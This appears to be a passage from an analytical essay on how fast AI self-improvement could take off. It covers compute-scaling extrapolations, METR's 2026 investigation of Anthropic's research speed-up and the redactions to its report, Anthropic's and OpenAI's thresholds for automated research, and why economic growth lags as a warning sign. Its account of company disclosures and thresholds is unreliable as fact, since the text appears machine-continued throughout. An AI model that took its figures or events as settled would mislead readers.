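The new method's gain over the old one grows about 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. At the frontier of 10^27 FLOP, the new method should need a twentieth of the old one's compute. That 20-fold saving equals 2.1 years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year, or 1.1 years of overall progress at Greenblatt's estimate of 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute.

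Next, the company has to work out how much more compute it could put into one run. Suppose it could use 50 times the compute of its last model by stopping nearly everything else. Since matching the old model now takes a twentieth of that model's compute, the new run would have 20 × 50 = 1,000 times the compute needed to match it, which equals 2.6 years of overall progress. If the company could only double the compute, the product would be 40, or 1.4 years. Neither comes close to Christiano's condition, in which budgets have grown 100,000-fold since the old methods stalled, but the thousandfold jump would still put the company far ahead of its rivals.

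The extrapolated gain could easily be wrong. The gain at the frontier would be about 7 instead of 20 if each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1.3, and about 64 if each multiplies it by 2. A fourth comparison at 10^24 FLOP would help, since the gain there would be about 3 in the first case and 8 in the second. Running the old method at that scale would cost around $700,000, which is little for a company about to commit billions.

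The old method's curve matters as much as the new one's. The most dangerous result would be that the old method's curve flattens far below the frontier even after careful retuning and the new method's doesn't, because the field would have been accumulating compute it can't use well. The company should also repeat the comparison with success rates on long tasks, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability.

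### What outsiders can observe

University researchers can run the first part of this test on published methods, because a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000 at the same price. They can't test methods that companies keep secret, and they can't afford to check the extrapolation at the frontier.

Anyone can follow chip sales, data-centre construction, revenue and the test scores of released models, and use them to estimate how much compute could suddenly move into one training run. These signs are much less useful for detecting a new method, because a sudden improvement in a released model might equally come from a larger training run or from a company holding back earlier versions. Christiano thought in 2021 that most apparent jumps in large fields came from private projects whose members had seen the progress all along.

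METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much outside measurements of AI progress depend on access to company data. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR needed their scores to measure how much progress had accelerated. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

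Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show others how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but withholding this information also means the public would probably not hear about a method that passed the test above until a model built with it came out.

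People inside a company can also be late to notice. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the filing and finds that Anthropic added a week later that this had already occurred.

### Thresholds for research speed

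AI companies' safety policies include research speed among the thresholds for stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for automated research at either a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress from the baseline rate.

Zinner sets out several conditions for the second route. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

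An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, could be read as meaning a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant a doubling of progress in AI's overall capabilities. The two measures differ widely. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the measured pace of progress had only about doubled.

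The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a higher bar. A model reaches the "high" level for self-improvement if it helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches "critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make generational improvements, such as the one from o1 to o3, five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

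We can compare these thresholds with the 11- to 25-fold faster algorithmic progress needed for a 100,000-fold gain within a year. Suppose effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from added compute and threefold from better algorithms. Doubling the pace means it grows 15 × 15 = 225-fold in a year. If compute still grows only fivefold, algorithms have to contribute 45-fold, which is about 3.5 times their normal speed on a logarithmic scale. By the same calculation, quintupling the pace requires algorithms to improve about 11 times as fast as normal.

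Anthropic's threshold is therefore an early warning, while OpenAI's "critical" level would be close to a hard takeoff already in progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would mean that algorithms were improving about three times as fast as before. This calculation treats everything except compute as algorithmic progress and assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same amount of capability.

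Anthropic's assessment changed quickly during 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its case on automated research was not adequately supported, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version and considered it plausible that the company had passed twofold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not.

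On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's trajectory. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi disputes the first statement, arguing that a confident denial is hard to justify because Mythos 5.2 is closely related to the models in METR's investigation. He reports that Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, also thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

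This is the clearest sign so far that the feedback loop has begun, but it doesn't show how fast takeoff will be. Better evidence would be how long it takes to go from a twofold to a fivefold pace. If that takes years, companies and governments can respond to each step, while a few months would look much more like a hard takeoff. Anthropic has not said publicly how much acceleration it expects or when.

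### Why economic growth is a late sign

A company can use a new model for research long before it sells it. During that time the model adds almost nothing to measured output, even if it speeds up the development of its successor. After release, customers have to reorganise their work around it, and statisticians need months to record the result. A test that requires several years of 7% growth can't produce a result until those years are over.

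Exponential growth from a small base causes a further delay. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so $50 billion of revenue is about 0.04% of it. Suppose one company's revenue started at that level in July 2026, grew tenfold every year, as Todd says Anthropic's has been doing, and was all new output. It would add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth in the first year and 3.6 in the second. With ordinary growth of about 3%, total growth would be just under 7% in the second year and about 37% in the third.

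The example shows that the 7% test could give little warning. Revenue would have risen a hundredfold before the test showed anything unusual, and about a year later world output would be growing by more than a third. Revenue is unlikely to grow tenfold a year for three more years, though, and some of it only replaces other spending.
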